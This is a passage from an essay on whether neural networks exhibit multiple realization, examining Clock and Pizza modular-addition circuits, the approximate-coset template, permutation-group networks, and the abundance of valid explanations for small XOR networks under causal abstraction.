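Condition (iv) needs a yardstick of this kind, but agreement between logits is a poor test of whether two networks use the same procedure. The logits of an exact Clock and an exact Pizza at the same frequencies would have a correlation of 0.90, the square root of 0.81. Those of two exact Clocks with no frequency in common, like the main network and seed 2 in the table of frequencies, would have a correlation of 0. Changing the frequencies can therefore lower the correlation far more than changing the procedure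 does, so a correlation close to 0.446 can't establish that two networks share a procedure. The checks against the Pizza formula are stronger evidence.

Even with a better measure, a difference larger than the variation between seeds isn't sufficient for multiple realization. Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule so that every unit in the first layer received an equally strong learning signal. This raised the effective number of units in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, while changing the seed shifted it by only a few. The networks with more units in use were more robust to random deletion of units, and those with fewer adapted to subtraction more than twice as fast.

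This difference matters to someone studying damage or further training. But if both networks perform the same operations, the difference fails condition (iii), just as splitting one unit of the |x| network into two does.

### Attention, width and mixtures

Models A and B differ in architecture, so it would be natural to conclude that the architecture determines the procedure. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training networks between the two. They replaced the attention proportions $M$ with

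$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. The number $\alpha$ is the attention rate. At $\alpha = 0$ the network is Model A, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is Model B.

Among networks with embeddings of length 128 and circular representations, low attention rates led to Pizzas and high ones to Clocks, with a clear transition in between. When the researchers also varied the width, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock, and the boundary between Pizzas and Clocks was almost a straight line. They attribute this to a wider network gaining more capacity in its linear layers than in its attention, since attention still contributes only a single proportion for each pair of positions. Two networks with the same attention rate can therefore learn different procedures because one is wider.

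They then trained networks of width 1,024 with full attention. After several attempts, they got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent, which makes it a Pizza. Standard attention allows a network to multiply, but the network can still learn modular addition without multiplying. The need for several attempts suggests that the seed matters too.

A network can also change procedure during training. In one run with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared. Because the transition between the two regimes is continuous, Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

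I don't think hybrid networks show that Clock and Pizza are the ends of a single scale, and therefore one kind of mechanism. To explain a hybrid, we need both the Clock and the Pizza, and we also need to know which circles use which. By contrast, when we shift work between the two halves of a split unit, the same explanation applies at every point. A hybrid network combines two kinds of mechanism, much as a hybrid car combines a petrol engine and an electric motor.

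Most of the networks fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, 34.31 per cent had circular embeddings. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent. Zhong and colleagues described some of the other embeddings as lines or three-dimensional curves, and left them for later study.

These results don't necessarily mean that most networks add by some unknown procedure. To count as circular, a network had to score at least 99.5 per cent on a measure of how closely the main directions of its embeddings follow single waves. Some of the curves resemble Lissajous figures, which come from plotting a wave of one frequency against a wave of another. A network could produce such a curve by using ordinary circles but mixing their coordinates. Still, adding correctly isn't enough to show that a new network runs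 the Clock or the Pizza.

### Is this multiple realization?

To ask whether the Clock and the Pizza are two realizations of addition modulo 59, we can let S1 group networks by their top answers and S2 group them by the operations they use to combine the inputs.

Models A and B meet condition (i) because both add correctly. They meet condition (ii) because the Clock needs multiplication and the Pizza needs only addition and absolute values. They meet condition (iii) because these operations produce the answer.

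One possible objection to condition (ii) is that the difference between the two procedures is smaller than it sounds. ReLU units can approximate multiplication, and Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in most of their network's units, so both procedures might be ways of using the same bend in the ReLU function.

But averaging also discards information that multiplication keeps. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. A procedure that has only the midpoint can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, but the Clock can. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints for 0 + 29 and 1 + 30 are only 0.003 apart at frequency 1, while the Clock's points for the two answers are 0.21 apart. This explains why, with only one circle, Model A fails on certain pairs and Model B doesn't. So I think the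 procedures differ in more than how we describe them.

The demand for matched grain leads to a more serious objection. The two procedures agree on the top answer but not on the logits, so a finer description of the function gives us two functions:

| Description of the function | Description of the procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top answers | Adds on a circle | One function, one procedure |
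| Top answers | Multiplies coordinates, or averages points | One function, two procedures |
| Logits | Multiplies coordinates, or averages points | Two functions, two procedures |

As with hunger, only the middle row looks like multiple realization, and someone could attribute that appearance to mismatched grain. The same point is a problem for condition (iv), because if the difference between Clock and Pizza corresponds to a difference in logits, the two networks might differ in the way a slow watch differs from a fast one.

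The difference in procedure could remain, at least in principle, even if the logits were the same. Suppose we add a step to the Pizza that divides each midpoint by its distance from the centre. This moves the midpoint out to the edge of the circle, and doubling its angle then gives exactly the point that the Clock reaches. This always works modulo 59, because no midpoint falls exactly on the centre. The modified Pizza has the same logits as the Clock for every pair, but it still averages the inputs where the Clock multiplies them. Nobody seems to have reported a trained network that does this, so the example doesn't show that Models A and B compute the same logits. It does show that the difference between averaging and multiplying is more than a difference in logits, so the comparison with the two watches fails.

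We also need an independent reason to say that networks with different logits compute different functions. The Pizza's logits don't provide one by themselves, because Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of units. If we count the logits as part of the function, no experiment could find a Clock and a Pizza of this kind that share a function.

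Some purposes provide an independent reason to compare more than the networks' top answers. If someone uses the logits to judge how confident a network is, or wants to know which sums will go wrong when noise is added, Models A and B differ in a way that matters, so they fail condition (i). If the question is how networks get the right answer, the top answers are the natural choice. Models A and B then meet all four conditions and are good candidates for two genuine realizations of addition modulo 59.

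This verdict depends on treating multiplication and averaging as different kinds of mechanism. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject that classification and argue that both architectures implement the same algorithm.

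## One abstract algorithm for Clock, Pizza and group networks

Several of the same researchers had described the relation differently earlier in 2025. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ, but called them different realizations of one algorithmic template. On that view, the two circuits are a candidate for multiple realization, and the template is the kind they both realize. If both architectures implement one algorithm in the same way, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, they are not a case of multiple realization.

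### Cosets, exact and approximate

The template takes its name from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace a sum modulo a large number with several sums modulo smaller ones. Since 6 = 2 × 3, every number from 0 to 5 has its own combination of remainders:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

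To add 4 and 5 modulo 6, we can add their remainders on division by 2 and by 3 separately. For division by 2 we get 0 + 1 = 1, so the answer is 1, 3 or 5. For division by 3 we get 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves remainder 0, so the answer is 0 or 3. Only 3 is on both lists, and it is also the remainder when 4 + 5 = 9 is divided by 6. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees exactly one such answer whenever the smaller moduli multiply to the large one and no two of them share a factor greater than 1.

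Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. A wave can pick out a coset. For example, modulo 6, a wave of frequency 2 that peaks at 0 has the value 1 at 0 and 3, and −½ at the other four numbers, so a ReLU unit that receives this wave is active only on the coset {0, 3}.

This doesn't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues noticed that something close to it still happens, and they illustrate it by comparing 66 with 67 at frequency 11. For a wave that peaks at 0, the values are:

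| Number | 0 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modulo 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.892 | 0.592 |

Modulo 66, all the multiples of 6 share one position on the circle, so they form a coset. Modulo 67, numbers 6 apart are next to each other instead, and the wave falls off gradually from each number to the next.

An approximate coset is an unbroken run of neighbours on the circle. If neighbours are $d$ apart, it has the form

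$$\{c - rd,\ \dots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \dots,\ c + sd\}.$$

For frequency 17 modulo 59, $d$ is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. A wave of this frequency that peaks at 0 has the value 0.994 at 7 but is negative at 1.

### The template

McCracken and colleagues assume that each unit in the first ReLU layer has a single frequency. With $w$ for $2\pi$ times the frequency divided by $n$, the unit receives

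$$\cos(w(a-u)) + \cos(w(b-v)),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the inputs to which it responds most strongly. Its output weight for each answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(w(c-u-v))$, so it favours the answer $u+v$.

Suppose a unit has frequency 1 modulo 59 and its input peaks at $a = 14$ and $b = 15$. It raises the logit for 29 most, which is right for 14 + 15. For 20 + 20, its input is still 1.66 out of a possible 2, and it still raises the logit for 29 most, although the answer is 40. A network therefore needs many units with different peaks. Together, the units of one frequency produce logits close to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the same form as the Clock's.

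The step $d$ also makes units with different frequencies comparable. If we list a frequency-17 unit's responses at 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, instead of at 0, 1, 2, 3, they trace a single wave. McCracken and colleagues reordered the responses of one unit each from a network without attention and from Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B, and all three then looked alike.

Their template has few requirements:

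1. Choose some frequencies at random. Their number should grow only as fast as the logarithm of $n$.
2. For each frequency, create units that respond to waves of that frequency, with peaks placed so that the units pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.
3. Add up the units' effects on the logits and choose the highest.

The correct answer is the only one that does well on every circle, just as 3 was the only number on both lists.

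McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, which explores a maze by visiting every junction one step from the start, then every junction two steps away, and so on. Programmers can write this search with different data structures, and the compiled code will differ, but they would all call each version breadth-first search.

### How well trained networks fit

The researchers trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks of ReLU layers without attention) with one to four layers. For each combination of learning rate and weight decay, they trained ten networks from different seeds. They then replaced the units with fitted waves, and a combination passed only if all ten networks still answered every question correctly. A large share of the combinations passed. This test, like the replacements Nanda and colleagues made, is stronger evidence than a close fit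 alone.

Separate waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough for every layer of the multilayer perceptrons, but only for the first layer of the transformers. Later transformer layers also needed waves in the sum $a+b$, the form the logits take.

Width also affected the fit. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each architecture at four widths, from 512 to 16,384 units. Units in the narrower networks often responded weakly to a second frequency, and this faded in wider networks. A few units in very wide networks had half a frequency, which earlier theories of these networks don't allow. A wave of half a frequency is still active on runs of neighbours, however.

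The number of frequencies changed much more abruptly. Earlier work had shown that a one-layer network learns all the available frequencies (29 of them modulo 59) if each number has its own input line instead of a learned embedding. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second layer or an embedding table reduces this to a handful, but they don't know why. In networks with embedding tables, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, for $n$ up to 4,999 in multilayer perceptrons and 4,013 in transformers.

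### How many frequencies are enough

One of the paper's theorems is meant to explain the logarithm. It models the logits as a sum of $m$ cosines with random frequencies, so the correct answer always scores $m$. We choose a probability of success $\rho$ and a margin $\delta$. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer will beat every other answer by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

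For addition modulo 59, with a success probability of 0.9 and a margin parameter of 0.1, this gives

$$m > \frac{8.155 + 3.219}{3.447 - 1} \approx 4.65,$$

so five frequencies are enough. The correct answer then scores 5, and every other answer scores below 4.5 at least nine times out of ten. For $n$ = 4,999 the same settings require only nine frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues call the argument a heuristic. It assumes that all frequencies contribute equally and replaces each cosine with a simpler formula that is accurate only near the peak. The last step also uses a rough approximation that makes the requirement stricter than necessary. Four random frequencies would fail only about 6 per cent of the time according to the estimate just before that step.

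The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, not a required one. For $n$ = 113 it gives six, but the five Clock networks that Nanda and colleagues examined each had three to five. Other choices of $\rho$ and $\delta$ give other numbers, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which choice best describes a real network. A count of four or seven therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theorem. How fast the count grows with $n$ is a better test, since a network that kept learning all the available frequencies would have about 2,500 at $n$ = 4,999.

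### Do the Clock networks average after all?

The template leaves the peaks $u$ and $v$ open, and the later study by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues is about where they fall. If every unit has the same peak for both inputs, so that $u = v$, then everything the units of one frequency receive can be calculated from two numbers:

$$\cos(wa)+\cos(wb) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin(wa)+\sin(wb).$$

These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint that a Pizza uses, and their possible values fill a disc. If $u$ and $v$ vary independently, the units depend on four numbers, the two coordinates of $a$ and the two of $b$. The possible values then form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

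The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which pair of inputs made each unit most active. In networks with fixed attention and networks with standard attention, the two inputs in the pair were mostly equal or nearly equal, and the distributions for these two architectures were almost indistinguishable. The pairs were spread out only in networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding or attending to them. The researchers also counted the holes in the shapes formed by the units' inputs, which indicated mostly discs in the first layer of the attention networks and toruses in the concatenating networks.

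Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined Zhong and colleagues' Model B, the standard example of a Clock. At one of its frequencies, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in what the units receive, as in a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

Their theorem can't establish this by itself, because it assumes that each unit receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. A Clock that multiplied its inputs in the attention layer would break that assumption. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how closely the units in trained networks fit it. The products that Nanda and colleagues found in their ReLU layer need not be a counterexample, since applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves produces terms that behave like products.

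Zhong and colleagues' interventions are harder to explain away. When they restricted each network to a single circle, Model A failed at particular differences between the inputs and Model B didn't. A network that had only the midpoint should fail there too. The remaining 1 per cent of the variance might explain Model B's success, because it matters most for nearly opposite inputs, whose midpoint carries almost no signal. Removing it from Model B would test this directly. If Model B then failed at the same differences as Model A, it would have been using something beyond the midpoint, and the two networks would still differ in kind. If nothing changed, the difference between them would need another explanation.

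Until someone does this, it is less certain that Models A and B are two realizations of modular addition than that averaging differs from multiplying. If Model B also averages, S2 puts both networks in the same kind, so the pair fails condition (ii).

The disc and the torus are then another candidate. Adding the coordinates of the two inputs turns the torus into the disc, but this can't be reversed, because the sum no longer determines the separate positions. The same loss of information distinguished averaging from multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless treat the two shapes as members of one class, and as support for universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They also report that torus networks need only one ReLU layer to reach the circle of answers, and that their units' activity depends little on the distance between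 the inputs. By the four conditions, that is a difference in how the networks add, even if one formula relates the two shapes.

### Two algorithms for one kind of network

Researchers who study networks trained on permutations have disagreed in a different way. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, and the network has to predict the result of two rearrangements in a row. Their order matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition. Both addition and this task combine elements of a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to a few fixed rules.

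Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any such task. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The network would proceed as follows:

1. Look up the matrices of the two inputs.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest for the correct answer.

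For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the total is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number these two representations need. Networks trained from other seeds relied on other representations. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks share principles but not particular circuits.

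Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a one-number representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They concluded that the networks use cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move an object from place 5 to place 1.

Suppose a unit has to check whether two permutations together move the object in place 5 to place 1. They do if the first moves it to some place $j$ and the second moves it from $j$ to place 1. The first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit's input, depending on where it moves the object. The second subtracts the number for the place whose object it moves to place 1. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. Otherwise the total is positive or negative. The ReLU turns a negative total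 into zero, so a second unit with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting place and destination, identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99.2 per cent of units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most barely varied within them. The coset account predicts that the networks should work better with an absolute value in place of the ReLU, because one unit can then detect both kinds of mismatch. With this change, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Stander and colleagues think the logits match the representation theory only because permutations that share many cosets also have high diagonal totals.

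Two teams had trained the same kind of network on the same task and described it differently, one as multiplying matrices and the other as using cosets. This is not a case of multiple realization, because nobody had found two networks that differed in this way.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined these networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and found that both teams had identified a real property of them. For permutations of five objects, one representation uses matrices that act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, which the matrices only rearrange. Each unit's weights are built from these vectors. The unit's responses are therefore combinations of entries in the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The responses are also constant across all the permutations that send a given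 vector to the same place, and those permutations form a coset.

Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how ReLU units could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues didn't explain why a unit uses its particular numbers when many others would also cancel. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The first needs a set of only 5 vectors, and so at least 25 units, while the second needs 10 vectors and at least 100 units.

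Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input, since a correct explanation should allow shortcuts that an incorrect one doesn't. Their method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks, many of which departed from the account. A similar proof based on cosets alone gave no guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues point out that a cleverer proof might have done better.

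They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention that turns out as an account predicts may therefore be weak evidence for that account if other accounts predict the same result.

### Are Clock and Pizza realizations of the template?

Whether Clock and Pizza realize the same template in different ways depends on how much we include in the template. A strict version requires first-layer units to receive a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, as McCracken and colleagues assume. An exact Clock doesn't fit this version because it has already calculated the point for $a+b$ before the ReLU layer, so Clock and Pizza can't be different realizations of it. Networks with discs and networks with toruses do fit it.

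A looser version of the template only requires units that respond to waves and pick out approximate cosets containing the answer. An exact Clock and an exact Pizza both fit this version, so they meet condition (i). They meet condition (ii) if S2 separates multiplying from averaging. They meet condition (iii) because these operations are how each network finds the right approximate cosets, and condition (iv) because two Clocks with different frequencies don't differ in this way. The two procedures then count as genuine realizations of the template as well as of modular addition. This conclusion comes from applying Polger and Shapiro's conditions. McCracken and colleagues use the word "realizations" without any such test in mind.

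Someone who insists on comparing descriptions at the same level of detail could reply that the template is a coarse description, while "multiplies" and "averages" are detailed ones. At the template's level of detail, both circuits find approximate cosets, so their descriptions no longer differ.

From the template, we can predict that removing a frequency will damage the network, and that the strongest wrong answers will usually be those close to the correct one on several circles. Both predictions hold for Clocks and Pizzas, so we can ignore how a network combines its inputs if these are all we need. But to predict which input pairs will fail when only one circle is left, we need to know whether the network averages its inputs, which is a real difference between Clocks and Pizzas that the template leaves out.

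### When a template fits everything

Bechtel and Mundale's critics objected that a coarse enough description of a brain area merely restates its function. A template has the same problem if every network that adds correctly fits it. From finding that a network fits, we would learn only that the network adds correctly.

We can check this by looking for a correct network that the template excludes. One is a lookup table with 3,481 units, each active for just one pair of inputs and connected to the right answer. It adds perfectly, but none of its units responds to a single wave. Going through the requirements one at a time shows which of them exclude anything:

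| Requirement | A correct network it excludes |
|---|---|
| First-layer units respond to single waves | The lookup table |
| The number of frequencies grows with log *n* | One-layer networks without embeddings, which learn about *n*/2 |
| First-layer units are active on approximate cosets | None that already meets the first requirement |
| Later units are active on combinations of approximate cosets | None |

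The third requirement adds nothing because any wave is positive on a run of neighbours, and any such run of three or more counts as an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect and remark that the proof is short because the definition is so powerful. The last requirement is even weaker because every possible pattern of responses to the numbers is a combination of approximate cosets. If we take the approximate coset from $c-d$ to $c+2d$ and subtract the one from $c-d$ to $c+d$, only $c+2d$ is left, and we can isolate any number this way.

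The template therefore has some content, but that content comes from its claims about the waves and the frequency count, which could have failed the tests above. Researchers widely agree that training on modular addition regularly produces circular structure, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in support. But a network can use circles without doing anything that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

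McCracken and colleagues first expected networks trained modulo numbers with several factors to use the exact theorem. In 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, they found that the networks did favour frequencies that produce exact cosets. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that produce no exact cosets, and units for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The exact theorem was wrong as a general account, so the researchers widened the idea of a coset to cover both kinds of unit. This was reasonable given the similarity, but it also removed the part of the hypothesis that had failed.

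Wu and colleagues unified two accounts in the opposite way, by requiring units to satisfy both earlier descriptions and adding further conditions on how the units fit together. Their account is more specific than either earlier one, which is why it could fail for half the networks and why it explained which representations networks tend to learn.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. They cite Stander and colleagues' permutation networks as support, but in 2025 they had not studied the many groups between addition and permutations. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) have since examined one such family of groups, using networks that add lists of numbers modulo a prime. They identify the algorithm as a multidimensional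 Chinese remainder theorem. This supports the conjecture if researchers define an approximate coset for a new group before they look inside the networks. If they instead adapt the theorem to each group afterwards, no result could count against the conjecture.

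## Small XOR networks that fit several explanations

To apply either of the philosophers' tests to trained networks, we have to say which algorithm each network runs, and this assumes that the question has a definite answer. The rival accounts of the permutation networks turned out to be compatible, so they did not undermine this assumption. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, and found that thousands of explanations of a single network passed the usual checks.

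Their networks compute XOR, short for "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

### Interchange interventions on a small network

Researchers often test a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, like the one on the networks for |x|. We can do this by hand for the following XOR network, which has three units in its first layer and two in its second:

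$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q+r),\qquad t = \mathrm{ReLU}(r),\qquad \text{output} = s - t$$

We read an output above ½ as 1 and any other output as 0.

| Inputs (a, b) | p | q | r | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
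| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network computes "at least one, but not both". On this account, s records whether at least one input is 1, and t records whether both are. We can test the claim about t as follows:

1. Run the network on a "source" input, such as (1, 1), and note that t is 1.
2. Run it on a "base" input, such as (1, 0), but set t to 1. The output is now 1 − 1 = 0.
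3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. At least one input is 1, and "both" is now true as well, so the answer is 0, which matches the network.
4. Repeat this for every combination of base and source.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of combinations in which the network and the algorithm agree. It is 100 per cent for both t and s. An incorrect explanation can fail this test. For example, we could claim that t records "at least one" and s records "both", then take (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. At least one input is 1 in both pairs, so the algorithm still outputs 0. But the intervention changes t from 1 to 0, so the network outputs 1.

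Interchange interventions are part of a more general theory called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. We need a translation $\tau$ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every permitted intervention $i$, these must satisfy

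$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and Run gives the resulting values. In other words, we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate its state, or translate the change and then make it in the algorithm.

The small network also fits the explanation "one without the other", in which p records whether only a is 1, q records whether only b is 1, and the answer is 1 if either holds. If we take (0, 0) as the base and set p to its value for (1, 0), s becomes 1, t stays at 0, and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every other combination matches too.

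Both algorithms score perfectly, but they are compatible here because each correctly describes one layer and leaves out the other. The first layer separates the cases "only a", "only b" and "both", and the second combines them into "at least one" and "both". Causal abstraction allows an algorithm to leave out a layer. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a whole layer of four units corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

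### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a trained network with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched for explanations in two ways:

| Strategy | Search | Requirement | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where then what" | Try every circuit, then look for a logic gate that describes each unit in it | The circuit computes XOR perfectly by itself, and the gates fit the units' activity | 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations |
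| "What then where" | Choose an algorithm, then try every way of assigning its steps to groups of units | The interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent | 159 assignments |

They tried the second strategy with only two algorithms, "at least one, but not both" and "one without the other", and the network fitted both.

These figures overstate the number of different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another small XOR network. To describe a unit as a logic gate, we have to choose a cut-off and read activity above it as 1. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off of ½, we read the unit as 1 when at least one input is 1, and with a cut-off of 1½, only when both are. The 24 interpretations use only six different sets of cut-offs.

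Each set appears four times because different gates can produce the same values. For example, one unit in the circuit receives "not both" and "neither". Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so the unit's output is the same whether it is true when at least one input is true or just copies "not both". An intervention could tell these gates apart by making "neither" true and "not both" false, but the difference never affects an answer in normal operation. If we're asking how the network computes XOR, this difference fails condition (iii).

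Méloux and colleagues also tested that network against 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four fitted. These four are two formulas, each written in two ways. For example, "at least one and not both" means the same as "it is not the case that both or neither". The longer formula computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is 1, which never changes the result.

Some ambiguity remains after we remove these duplicates. "One without the other" keeps track of which input is 1, while "at least one, but not both" doesn't need to. The main network fitted both explanations, and we can't determine from the scores alone whether they describe different layers, as in the hand-made network, or are rival descriptions of the same units.

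The problem also grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one assignment of an algorithm to units, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Duplicates probably inflate these totals too, since a working circuit with a harmless extra connection would count as another circuit.

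### Any algorithm for any network

So far we've matched each step of an algorithm with particular units. In larger networks, a step may instead depend on a combination of many units. Researchers then use an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back into ordinary activity. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

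A change of coordinates can turn one algorithm into another. Geiger and colleagues discuss the task of determining whether two comparisons give the same result. One algorithm computes both comparisons and then checks whether their results match. Another computes the first comparison and the final answer, then copies the answer to the output. We can always recover the second comparison's result from the first one's result and the final answer, so a reversible map turns the second algorithm into the first.

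Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If researchers may use any reversible map, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, provided that:

- we could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
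- for every possible answer, each layer has some pattern of activity that leads to it;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Under the second assumption, a layer's activity identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore itself perform the computation that the researchers wanted to attribute to the network. It can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from the layer's activity and, after the swap, produce whatever activity makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

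Philosophers faced a similar problem earlier. Geiger and colleagues recount that early theories, including Putnam's in 1967, held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects their states. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that such mappings were too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that causal requirements aren't enough either if any map can be used to pick out the parts.

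They proved only that a suitable map exists, so they also tried to learn such maps. One experiment used small networks that compare two pairs of inputs and check whether the comparisons agree. With linear maps (here, rotations and reflections), the accuracy of the match fell sharply in the third layer, but with a flexible non-linear map it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random weights.

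They also tested Pythia, a family of language models of several sizes, on completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and answers with the other name. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters can't do this task, but non-linear maps still matched them to the algorithm. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

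### Consequences for the four conditions

With unrestricted maps, any two networks that satisfy the theorem's assumptions run every algorithm for their task. If S1 groups networks by algorithm, every such pair meets condition (i). If S2 separates networks by algorithm, no such pair meets condition (ii). We would then conclude, without examining any network, that every algorithm has many realizers and that no function is realized by different algorithms.

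Restricting the maps avoids this result, but the difference that condition (ii) requires could still be only in our descriptions of the networks. Suppose one researcher shows that network A computes "at least one, but not both", and another shows that network B computes "one without the other". They would seem to have found two realizations of XOR even if A and B were both copies of the hand-made network above, which fits both explanations.

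To rule this out, researchers should test both algorithms on both networks, using the same kind of map. For condition (ii), they need a test on which the two networks differ, such as Zhong and colleagues' single-circle test of Models A and B, in which only Model A failed on certain pairs. This contrast holds whichever formula someone prefers for describing the networks.

Failing to find a map is weaker evidence of a difference. In the comparison task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer. All their maps scored about 50 per cent, but further experiments suggested that the network contained the information about the first input and that the maps weren't powerful enough to use it.

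### Restricting the maps

Allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, keeps Sutter and colleagues' theorem from applying. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

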